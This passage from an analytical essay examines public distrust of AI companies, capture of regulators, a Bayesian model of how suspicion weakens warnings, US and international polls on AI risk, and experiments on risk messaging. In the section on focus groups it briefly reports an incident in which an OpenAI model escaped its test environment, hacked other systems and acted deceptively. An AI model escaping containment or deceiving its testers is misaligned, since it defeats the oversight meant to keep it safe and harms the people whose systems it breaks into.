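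That is a serious problem for the theory, at least in its strong form. People may say they distrust a government because they dislike its policy. But a change in trust that a survey produces in a few minutes may not work like distrust held for decades, and redistribution is only one kind of policy. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, combined 61 studies and found that trust was weakly to moderately related to policy preferences and compliance. About 77 percent of the data came from surveys that questioned people only once, which can't show whether trust or the policy preference came first. I would be surprised if political distrust did nothing, but the evidence does not justify assuming that it blocks policies by itself.

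### When the same voter distrusts both

The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to rules that require different sacrifices from voters. Most voters would notice no sacrifice under a law that makes frontier developers test their models and report the results. A voter who distrusts both companies and government may well prefer a poor inspector to none, as Aghion and colleagues predict. Under a long halt to AI development, she could lose cheaper services, new medicines or part of her pension, and she would have to trust officials to halt the right things and to end the halt when the danger had passed. Policing every computer on earth, which Thiel worries about, would require still more of her. Political distrust should reduce support most for the most demanding rules, which are also the ones that people who expect extinction tend to want.

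The accusation of regulatory capture complicates this, because it turns distrust of companies into distrust of the regulator. In the economists' model, even a corrupt regulator is useful, since bribes keep out some businesses and every uncivic business does equal harm. Frontier AI companies may not all be equally harmful. The developers with the most money for lobbying also train the most capable models, so a captured regulator could shut out small companies and let the dangerous ones operate. Someone who expects this has a sensible reason to oppose regulating even companies she distrusts. Surveys can measure how many people reason this way.

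### Populists and experts

Many of the people who ask for AI regulation are scientists, and populism could turn the public against them. Merkley's (2020) *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* gives some evidence for this. Merkley measured anti-intellectualism, a generalised mistrust of intellectuals and experts, using the General Social Survey and his own survey of 3,600 Americans recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People with more of this mistrust were more likely to reject scientific positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation, especially if they followed politics closely. When Merkley told people what most experts thought, the most anti-intellectual respondents moved further away from the experts' view. Populist rhetoric strengthened the link between people's anti-intellectualism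 and their response to such messages, even when the rhetoric was not about experts.

Still, populism and anti-intellectualism are different. Aragona, who interviewed Merkley for a podcast, quotes him as writing that the two are connected but that anti-intellectualism "should not be seen as a component" of populism.

Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, surveyed citizens of nine European countries about three attitudes: hostility to ordinary politics, belief in expertise, and elitism. About 12 percent of people had a technocratic profile, combining all three. Populists shared the technocrats' hostility to politics and rejected their elitism but, surprisingly, also wanted more expertise in government. Americans may be similar, since an LSE blog post (2016) reports that over half of them thought decision-making by unelected experts was a fairly or very good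 system.

Populists can want experts in government and still react badly to what experts tell them. Part of the explanation may be that Bertsou and Caramani asked about experts compared with politicians, a comparison that favors experts. Another part is probably motive. *Anti-intellectualism amid the COVID-19 pandemic* examines hostile tweets about Anthony Fauci, who advised the American government on the pandemic. The tweets attacked scientists' motives more often than they attacked their knowledge or portrayed them as opposed to the people. A populist who respects scientists' knowledge can still refuse to be governed by people she thinks are corrupt.

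For AI, this suggests that populists object much more to an expert who says "trust us to decide" than to one who says that billionaires are endangering everybody, which is itself a fairly populist message. A scientist who has left the industry can deliver that message more easily than an executive can. A rule that leaves the final decision to elected officials should also provoke less resistance than one that gives it to a panel of specialists. But many safety rules need specialists, so changing the messenger can't entirely remove the problem.

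### Baptists and bootleggers

A voter who accepts that the scientists are sincere may still notice who else wants the rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled that when he reviewed federal regulations, he expected companies to hate costly rules and was confused to find that some feared he would remove them. He explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day.

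Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adds that regulation lasts when both groups want it. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers, who are much less visible, supply money. Bootleggers also care about the details of a rule, because they want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would not support a ban on drinking. One of Yandle's examples is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because the law removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

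The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, on a podcast that his firm sponsored (Fortune, 2023). He likened calls for regulation to the push for Prohibition, which he said drew both sincere believers and people who stood to get rich. A year later, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that Altman's request for licensing might be altruistic ("who can know?") but could also give OpenAI an advantage if it helped write the standards for everyone else. On this reading, Altman is both a Baptist and a potential bootlegger.

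The theory doesn't discredit a rule, though people often use it as if it did. Dirty air was harmful regardless of who sold the coal, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, observes that an alliance of this kind "need not be cynical". Yandle remarks that once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", which I take as a reason for caution. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary proves very little. Opponents of regulation have a similar alliance between people who sincerely believe in open software and investors who would profit from having no rules.

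The theory is more useful for assessing a bill. Yandle's warning signs include standards that are tougher on new firms than on existing ones, exemptions for firms that entered the market first, and rules that require a particular technology. A licence that only a large company can afford would fit the pattern. A duty that applies only to the largest developers doesn't fit it well, unless they already meet it and their nearest rivals don't.

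Yandle's theory also implies a trade-off for supporters of a safety law. Industry support should help a bill pass and last, but Yandle's bootleggers give theirs quietly, whereas AI executives sign public letters. Each endorsement from a chief executive may win votes in the legislature but also give the public another reason to think the law is meant to enrich AI companies. Yandle chose his cases because they fit his theory, so we can't use them to judge which effect is larger.

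### What a distrusted warning is worth

Suspicion also changes how much people can learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is serious. An honest speaker would warn her 90 percent of the time if it is serious and, by mistake, 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A schemer would always warn her, whether or not the danger is serious.

If she is sure that the speaker is honest, she can work out her new belief by Bayes' theorem, which compares how often a warning would occur in each case. The danger is serious and the speaker warns in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases. The danger is not serious and the speaker warns anyway in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent. So after a warning she should think the danger serious with probability 18/34, or about 53 percent. If she is sure that the speaker is a schemer, the warning tells her nothing and she stays at 20 percent.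 The cases in between are more interesting:

| Chance of a schemer, before the warning | Belief that the danger is serious, after it | Chance of a schemer, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 25% |
| 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 50% | 28% | 75% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

Even slight suspicion weakens the warning a lot, since the first 10 points of suspicion reduce its force as much as the last 50. The warning also hurts the speaker's reputation, because a listener who thinks the danger unlikely doesn't expect honest people to warn her very often. At even odds, hearing the warning raises her belief in the danger by only 8 points and her belief in the scheme by 25.

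More warnings may not persuade a listener who suspects the speakers of coordinating. If ten people warned her, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of being a schemer, her belief that the danger is serious would rise to 96 percent. That figure is too high, because real experts read the same papers and talk to each other. If she instead thinks the ten are equally likely to be all honest or all part of one plot, ten warnings raise her belief only to 25 percent, less than one warning would. Ten honest people judging separately would all warn her only about a third of the time even if the danger were serious, so she sees their unanimity as a sign of coordination. Conspiracy framing adds this suspicion to ordinary doubt about a speaker, which may be why a long list of signatories impresses few people beyond those who already trust the signatories.

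In all of these cases, the warning either makes her more worried or has no effect. A warning backfires when it moves people away from what it argues for. For that to happen here, she must also believe that schemers are more likely to warn when the danger is not serious. She might think, for example, that a company with a deadly product would keep quiet to protect its sales. If schemers always warn about false dangers but only 40 percent of the time about real ones, a warning from someone she is sure is a schemer lowers her belief in the danger from 20 percent to 9 percent. With these numbers, the warning backfires only if she is more than 54 percent sure that the speaker is a schemer. People could also react against a speaker they dislike without any such reasoning, which is one way to read Merkley's result. Experiments on AI warnings can show whether either kind of backfire happens.

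A warning can lower support for a rule more easily than it lowers belief in the danger. For the listener who started at even odds, the warning raised her fear of AI from 20 to 28 percent and her suspicion that the speaker is scheming from 50 to 75 percent. If she thinks a law backed by a schemer would give the schemer control of the market, she may end up more afraid of AI but less willing to vote for the law.

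### How a costly signal helps

Honest people and schemers can both issue warnings easily, so schemers' warnings badly damage the credibility of honest ones. A costly signal, such as giving up a fortune in shares, helps people tell the two apart because schemers are less willing to send it.

Suppose the warning comes with a financial sacrifice so large that only one schemer in twenty would make it, while honest speakers behave as before. The listener who gives even odds that the speaker is honest then goes from 20 percent to 49 percent, nearly as far as if she had been certain of the speaker's honesty. If the sacrifice also deterred half of the honest speakers who would otherwise have warned her, she would still reach 45 percent. The warning remains persuasive because the sacrifice deters schemers much more than honest speakers.

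The size of a sacrifice is a poor guide to its value as a signal. If a company spends a billion dollars on caution and expects to earn it back from customers, recruits or a friendly regulator, a schemer might do the same. An employee who resigns and gives up shares has a harder time getting the money back, though a sceptic can still suspect him of wanting fame or a job with an activist group. The audience also has to be able to see what was given up, which was the problem with Anthropic's delay.

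Even a perfect signal of the speaker's honesty can raise the listener's confidence that the warning is correct only to 53 percent in this example, because honest speakers sometimes raise false alarms. To be more confident, she needs a speaker with better judgement, or evidence about the AI systems that she, or someone she trusts, can check without relying on the speaker.

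## Surveys: what people who distrust AI companies want from government

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most want the government to regulate those companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it.

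The three totals come from separate questions, so they don't show that one large group distrusts the companies, fears what they are building and therefore wants them regulated.

### How much the three majorities overlap

Ignoring sampling error, these totals are consistent with anywhere from 33 to 73 percent of people holding all three views. The share would be 33 percent if the 26 percent who did not express distrust, the 27 percent who did not express concern and the 14 percent who did not support the standards were all different people. It would be 73 percent if the three majorities overlapped as much as possible.

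The totals are more informative about distrust and support alone, because at least 60 percent of the public must both distrust the leaders and support the standards. That is at least 81 percent of everyone who distrusts the leaders, so most people who distrust AI companies want this rule. But the totals can't show whether distrust makes people more likely to want it. If all the non-supporters distrust the leaders, support is 81 percent among people who distrust them and 100 percent among everyone else. If none of the non-supporters distrust the leaders, support is 100 percent among people who distrust them and 46 percent among everyone else.

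People who think the danger is invented would probably distrust the companies and be unconcerned about human survival. Only 25 percent told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, so the share of the public that is both distrustful and unconcerned could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent.

### Trust and support for slowing AI

Researchers can do better by looking at each person's answers together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,099 American adults who took the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023.

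The survey measured support for two kinds of policy on scales from 1 to 7. Support for slowing AI was the average of three answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow its development. Support for bans was the average of three answers about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers big enough to train it, and sentient AI. The typical respondent mildly favoured both, scoring 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans.

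The measure of trust in companies combined general trust in them with the beliefs that language model makers put safety over profits and that the makers of an AI can control all its versions. The measure of trust in government combined general trust in government with two beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A third measure covered trust in the technology, such as chatbots and robots. The measure of perceived risk averaged four answers, about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

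Bullock and colleagues then estimated how support varied with each kind of trust among people who were alike in the other kinds of trust and in age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. The table gives their results in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's answers spread. In the last two columns, the people compared also see equal risk.

| One standard deviation more of | Slowing AI | Bans | Slowing AI, at equal perceived risk | Bans, at equal perceived risk |
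|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

The results give some support to both theories about distrust. People who distrusted AI companies wanted more restriction, as Aghion and colleagues would predict, and people who distrusted government wanted less, as Hetherington would predict. Perceived risk mattered more than either kind of distrust.

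The result for government needs some care, because two of the three questions behind it are about whether governments *can* regulate AI. People who think governments can't do this have a reason not to ask for it, even if they think governments are honest. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09, which is small but still statistically significant.

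Without any adjustment, the relationship reverses, and people who said they trusted governments more were less keen on slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust the companies and the technology. Trust in governments and trust in companies had a correlation of about 0.7, so many voters distrust both, and fewer than the theories might suggest trust governments but not companies.

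The coefficients give a rough idea of what a voter who distrusts both government and the companies would want. If her trust in each is one standard deviation below average but her trust in the technology is average, the two kinds of distrust nearly cancel out, and her predicted support is 0.04 above average for slowing AI and 0.09 below average for bans. If she also distrusts the technology by the same amount, as people who distrust the companies usually do, her predicted support rises to 0.41 above average for slowing AI and 0.30 above average for bans. General distrust went with wanting more restriction, mainly because it included distrust of AI itself.

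People who distrusted the companies also tended to see more risk, with a correlation of −0.39 between trust in companies and perceived risk. This fits poorly with the idea that distrust leads people to dismiss the danger. But the risk measure combines extinction with more ordinary harms, and people may have been thinking of the ordinary ones.

These findings are correlations, and some people may dislike the companies because they already want AI stopped. The survey is also from 2023, before most of the accusations in this debate, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that its many questions about risk may have influenced people's answers.

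### A newer study that seems to disagree

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.133 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust. If this result is right, distrust of companies might slightly reduce support for regulation.

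The estimate of 0.133 points is weak evidence for that. Its standard error is 0.080, so it is compatible with no difference, and Lundgren and Tallberg treat it that way. Their alternative analysis only separated people who agreed that AI needs regulation from people who didn't. In that analysis, people with high trust had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference. Even so, 0.133 points is tiny on a seven-point scale where answers typically vary by 1.6 points.

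More importantly, the studies measured different outcomes. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", without specifying what the regulation would do or who would write it. People who trust technology firms can easily agree with that, especially since some of the firms' executives have asked for regulation. The AIMS questions were about slowing AI or banning parts of it, which would cost the companies a lot. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who saw similar risk, and when Bullock and colleagues did that, the link between company trust and support for bans disappeared. The two studies are compatible because trust in companies has little to do with whether people want some regulation, and more to do with whether they want rules that restrict the companies.

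The same pattern appears when people choose who should write the rules. Each of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. People who trusted technology firms slightly preferred government authorities, and people who didn't trust the firms had a stronger preference for government. The preference was also stronger among people who trusted their government. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes an earlier American study by David and colleagues (2024), in which people who trusted technology corporations preferred more self-regulation.

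The experiment also gives a rough idea of how receptive people might be to accusations of regulatory capture. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Having government develop it instead of firms made only about a quarter as much difference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Most people seem to care much more about what a rule is for than about who writes it. That could change in a real campaign, where opponents of a bill would explain why firms wanted to write it. People with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs cared much more about having government in charge than people with none of these advantages did. Accusations of capture may therefore matter more to the people who follow and influence policy than to most voters.

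### How many people think the warnings are marketing

People can distrust AI executives without believing that their warnings are a scheme. Politico asked about this more directly in a September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 American adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

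Landymore is right to call the sceptics a "loud minority", but goes too far in concluding that the public is largely "buying" what AI leaders say, because people can think a warning is sincere, or even correct, without trusting the person who gives it. If the Politico and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, at least 48 percent of the public distrust AI leaders but don't think the warnings are a marketing stunt, and this group makes up most of the people who distrust those leaders.

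A quarter of adults is still a lot of people, and the figure leaves out most versions of the accusation. People who think the warnings are meant to shut out competitors or bring about world government may not call them marketing. Pollsters do not seem to have measured how many people hold those views, or how many think the warnings are a distraction.

We also don't know what the 26 percent want from government, and the best-known accusers want opposite things. Politico asked all its respondents whether to pause AI development, and 48 percent said yes. Comparing the answers to the two questions would show how many of the 26 percent support a pause.

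The poll's timing may also have affected its results. Politico conducted it shortly after Coxon's resignation, which may have made the warnings look more sincere, and before Anthropic went public. A single poll can't show whether suspicion has grown since then.

### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Americans had grown more negative about AI before the September warnings made front-page news. In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll found nearly the same share, 53 percent, in late September. Much of the earlier worry was economic. In March, 70 percent thought AI would probably reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

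A question about daily life isn't a good test of a warning about extinction, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports more relevant figures. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Because these readings are three years apart, they can't separate the effect of the September warnings from that of other events, including large improvements in AI.

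Other polls in 2026 found Republicans less worried than Democrats. In May, before the warnings, Axios (2026) reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to have warmed to AI over the previous year. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that far fewer Republicans than Democrats called the risks very serious.

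| Poll | Answer | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Axios, May 2026 | More positive about AI than a year ago | 35% | 44% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
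| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Bullock and colleagues found no link in 2023 between ideology and support for slowing AI, though conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans. Since then, the main change is that liberals have become more worried. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring some people in his party. If so, it has kept conservatives' concern from rising but has not reduced it. In the Politico poll, slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause AI (44 percent) than to keep building powerful systems for their benefits (40 percent).

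How many people seem worried about AI depends a lot on the question. The 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned include 35 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned, while 17 percent told Politico they were almost certain AI could wipe everyone out. Answers to policy questions vary just as much. In October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). When Quinnipiac offered four options about pace, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

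The seven-country study was done too early to show how the September warnings affected people outside the United States, but it complicates Sacks's contrast between Chinese optimism and American distrust. Chinese respondents agreed at least as strongly as Americans that AI requires regulation, with averages of 5.6 and 5.4 out of 7. The two countries were level after Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for differences in age, education, attitudes and other factors. Optimism about AI evidently doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it, though Chinese respondents were less sure than Americans that the rules should put safety ahead of innovation.

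### Asking distrusted officials for rules

Americans want the government to act on AI but are unimpressed by the politicians who would have to do it. In an October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

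The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that voters already lacked confidence in either party to deal with the problems AI would create. In April, 51 percent of voters told Fox News that the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026).

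In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Political Wire summarised in *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and most wanted the government to write new regulations. So dissatisfaction with officials doesn't stop people from asking them for rules. This only partly answers Hetherington's theory, because a voter who complains that Congress is doing too little about AI may have no objection to giving it more power. The theory applies better to a voter who expects Congress to misuse that power or to botch the job, and Axios lists government overreach among the worries that are turning people against AI.

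*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which reviews earlier research, reports that some people who support legal restrictions in principle think current efforts are inadequate, while others think they are excessive. A total for "support regulation" counts both groups, though they would react very differently to a new federal agency.

Distrust of Washington may also lead people to defend state laws, since voters who don't expect much from Congress have a good reason to keep the state laws they already have. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked voters about federal pre-emption in June, September and November 2025 and reports "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" each time.

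People might also accept regulators who are neither politicians nor executives. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), adults' top three choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for strict rules, so its questions deserve some suspicion. But the result fits Bertsou and Caramani's finding that even populists want expertise in government, and Quinnipiac's finding that 86 percent supported independent standards. On 29 September, after Quinnipiac had finished its interviews, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, with outside assessments of their models but no new federal rules (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026),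 which is weaker than what people who distrust the companies had asked for.

### Agreeing with a rule and voting on it

People can tell a pollster that they support safety standards without giving anything up. Quinnipiac mentioned one drawback, slower development, but not higher prices, lost investment or a stronger China. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank this against safety.

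In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people had to choose between paired proposals, and the results were less one-sided. Many pairs contained two proposals with the same aim. After adjusting for this, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time when the other one aimed at innovation. That is a clear majority, but well below the 81 percent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that safety should come before innovation. The samples and questions differ, so the need to choose probably explains only part of the gap.

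A bigger problem for supporters of a safety law is that few voters treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high, so only about 2 percent both thought it likely and put AI in their top two.

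"Don't care" is a little unfair, since people can pick only two issues. Someone who can't pay her rent may reasonably put that first, particularly if she doubts that her vote will affect what AI companies do. But a legislator who wants to be re-elected will draw much the same conclusion, because she can ignore a popular safety bill with little risk if almost nobody will vote against her for it. At this stage, distrust of the companies may matter less than whether voters are paying attention. LeCun's accusation that Murphy was being "played" could sway a senator even if it persuaded no voters.

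The September warnings came after Jain's poll and may have pushed AI up the list. By the start of October, AI was a key issue in the midterm elections, and many candidates from both parties were running against its expansion, according to Claims Journal. The main reasons were data centers and jobs. Seventy-two percent of Americans said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March, partly because of rising electricity prices.

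When a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers have similar worries. A law against loss of control has wide support, but it competes for attention with problems that voters can see on their electricity bills. A candidate can win many of these voters by opposing the local data center, without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

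## Experiments on AI risk warnings: who is believed and what changes

Experiments can show how an AI executive's warning affects people who hear it, at least for the next few minutes. Polls can't, though they can show that many people distrust AI executives and fear AI. Supporters of safety rules have reason to worry that warnings from AI companies backfire.

A warning can affect whether people believe in the risk, whether they support rules, and whether they act on it, such as by signing a petition or changing their vote. These don't always go together. In Jain's poll, nearly all the voters who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two issues. Other people support safety rules without believing in catastrophe.

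### Belief in the danger

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, published their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news in the style of the New York Times. A control group read nothing.

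The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's average answers. An asterisk marks changes that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Belief | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
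| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, though on a ten-point version of the first question the increase was not significant after adjustment. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May. That fall was just short of statistical significance, and a larger experiment three weeks later did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

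This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about readers. It isn't conclusive, because participants rated each harm on its own scale and so could worry about all of them at once, and because five headlines are few compared with years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it also leaves open whether such talk diverts research money or regulators' attention.

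A rougher test from 2024 suggests that the form of an argument matters. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys of AI researchers, polled about 570 members of the American public. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated it again. In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

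Much of that movement was probably noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. So the 15 percent who became less worried are poor evidence that the arguments backfired.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results pointed out a simpler explanation than a reaction against experts: the argument put the experts' estimate of the risk at around 5 percent, while participants had started with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. Many participants could have trusted the experts completely and become less worried as a result. Anyone testing for backfire therefore has to check what the audience believed beforehand.

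A more recent study found larger changes in a much less typical audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares spoke about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, and none of them became less worried.

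These people had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction, and there was no control group. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have been unimpressed. Still, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for much of the event, so hearing counterarguments doesn't necessarily stop a warning from persuading people. Soares could reply to them, whereas the AI Impacts poll presented counterarguments without a reply.

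People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard became more worried, and two became less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar attempt to persuade AI experts with articles about safety. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to show that the articles had any effect.

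### Who gives the warning

None of these experiments kept the wording of a warning the same while changing the speaker. A direct test of whether people discount what AI companies say would give the same warning to several random groups, attributing it to a chief executive, a former employee, an academic or an official. Such a test is feasible, since Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomised both the content and the source of messages about AI in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, though those messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models.

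The closest evidence about chief executives comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to record their reactions while they listened to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

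Between the rounds, the full details of the Hugging Face incident came out. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had not heard it before, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them.

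This is encouraging for people who want to warn a suspicious public, since people don't have to trust an executive to take an incident seriously. But Engagious also made other changes to the second script, which admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. The published findings include no sample size, scores or sponsor, and Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random. The conservatives' response to the executives also sounds like indifference rather than backfire.

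Trust in a news outlet may also matter. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven news items about AI. Average concern rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after items from The Economist and CNN, and by 0.7 to 0.9 points after items from Fox News, which participants trusted less. However, the outlets ran different stories, which could explain the gap, and only 50 people saw each one.

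Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used a much better design in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. With funding from a Canadian research council, they randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a message about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative message lowered people's belief that AI helps the environment by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. Of the many outcomes they measured, only people's desire for an AI-enabled fridge differed significantly between the two messengers.

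That result probably doesn't apply to AI executives, though it would be reassuring if it did. AI companies are accused of profiting from their warnings, while scientists and journalists have no obvious way of profiting from a gloomy message about AI's electricity use.

Attaching a well-known name to a proposal can reduce support for it. In June 2026, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) tested a plan to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Sixty-nine percent of people supported it when the question mentioned no name, and 64 percent did when it mentioned the plan's author, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The margin of error for a comparison between two halves of the sample is about 5.6 points, so the overall drop could be due to chance. Republicans' support fell further, from 59 to 48 percent. Partisan dislike of a senator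 is different from suspicion of a company, but the result shows how a messenger could reduce support for a policy among one part of the public and not another.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without naming the speakers. They ran the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against pre-emption of state AI laws. More respondents agreed than disagreed with Altman's prediction that AI would speed up scientific progress (38 percent to 18 percent) and with Sacks's call to cut red tape for AI companies (35 percent to 21 percent). No respondents saw the same quotations with names attached, so the survey can't show whether naming the speakers would have lowered agreement.

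### When a speaker's interests help or hurt

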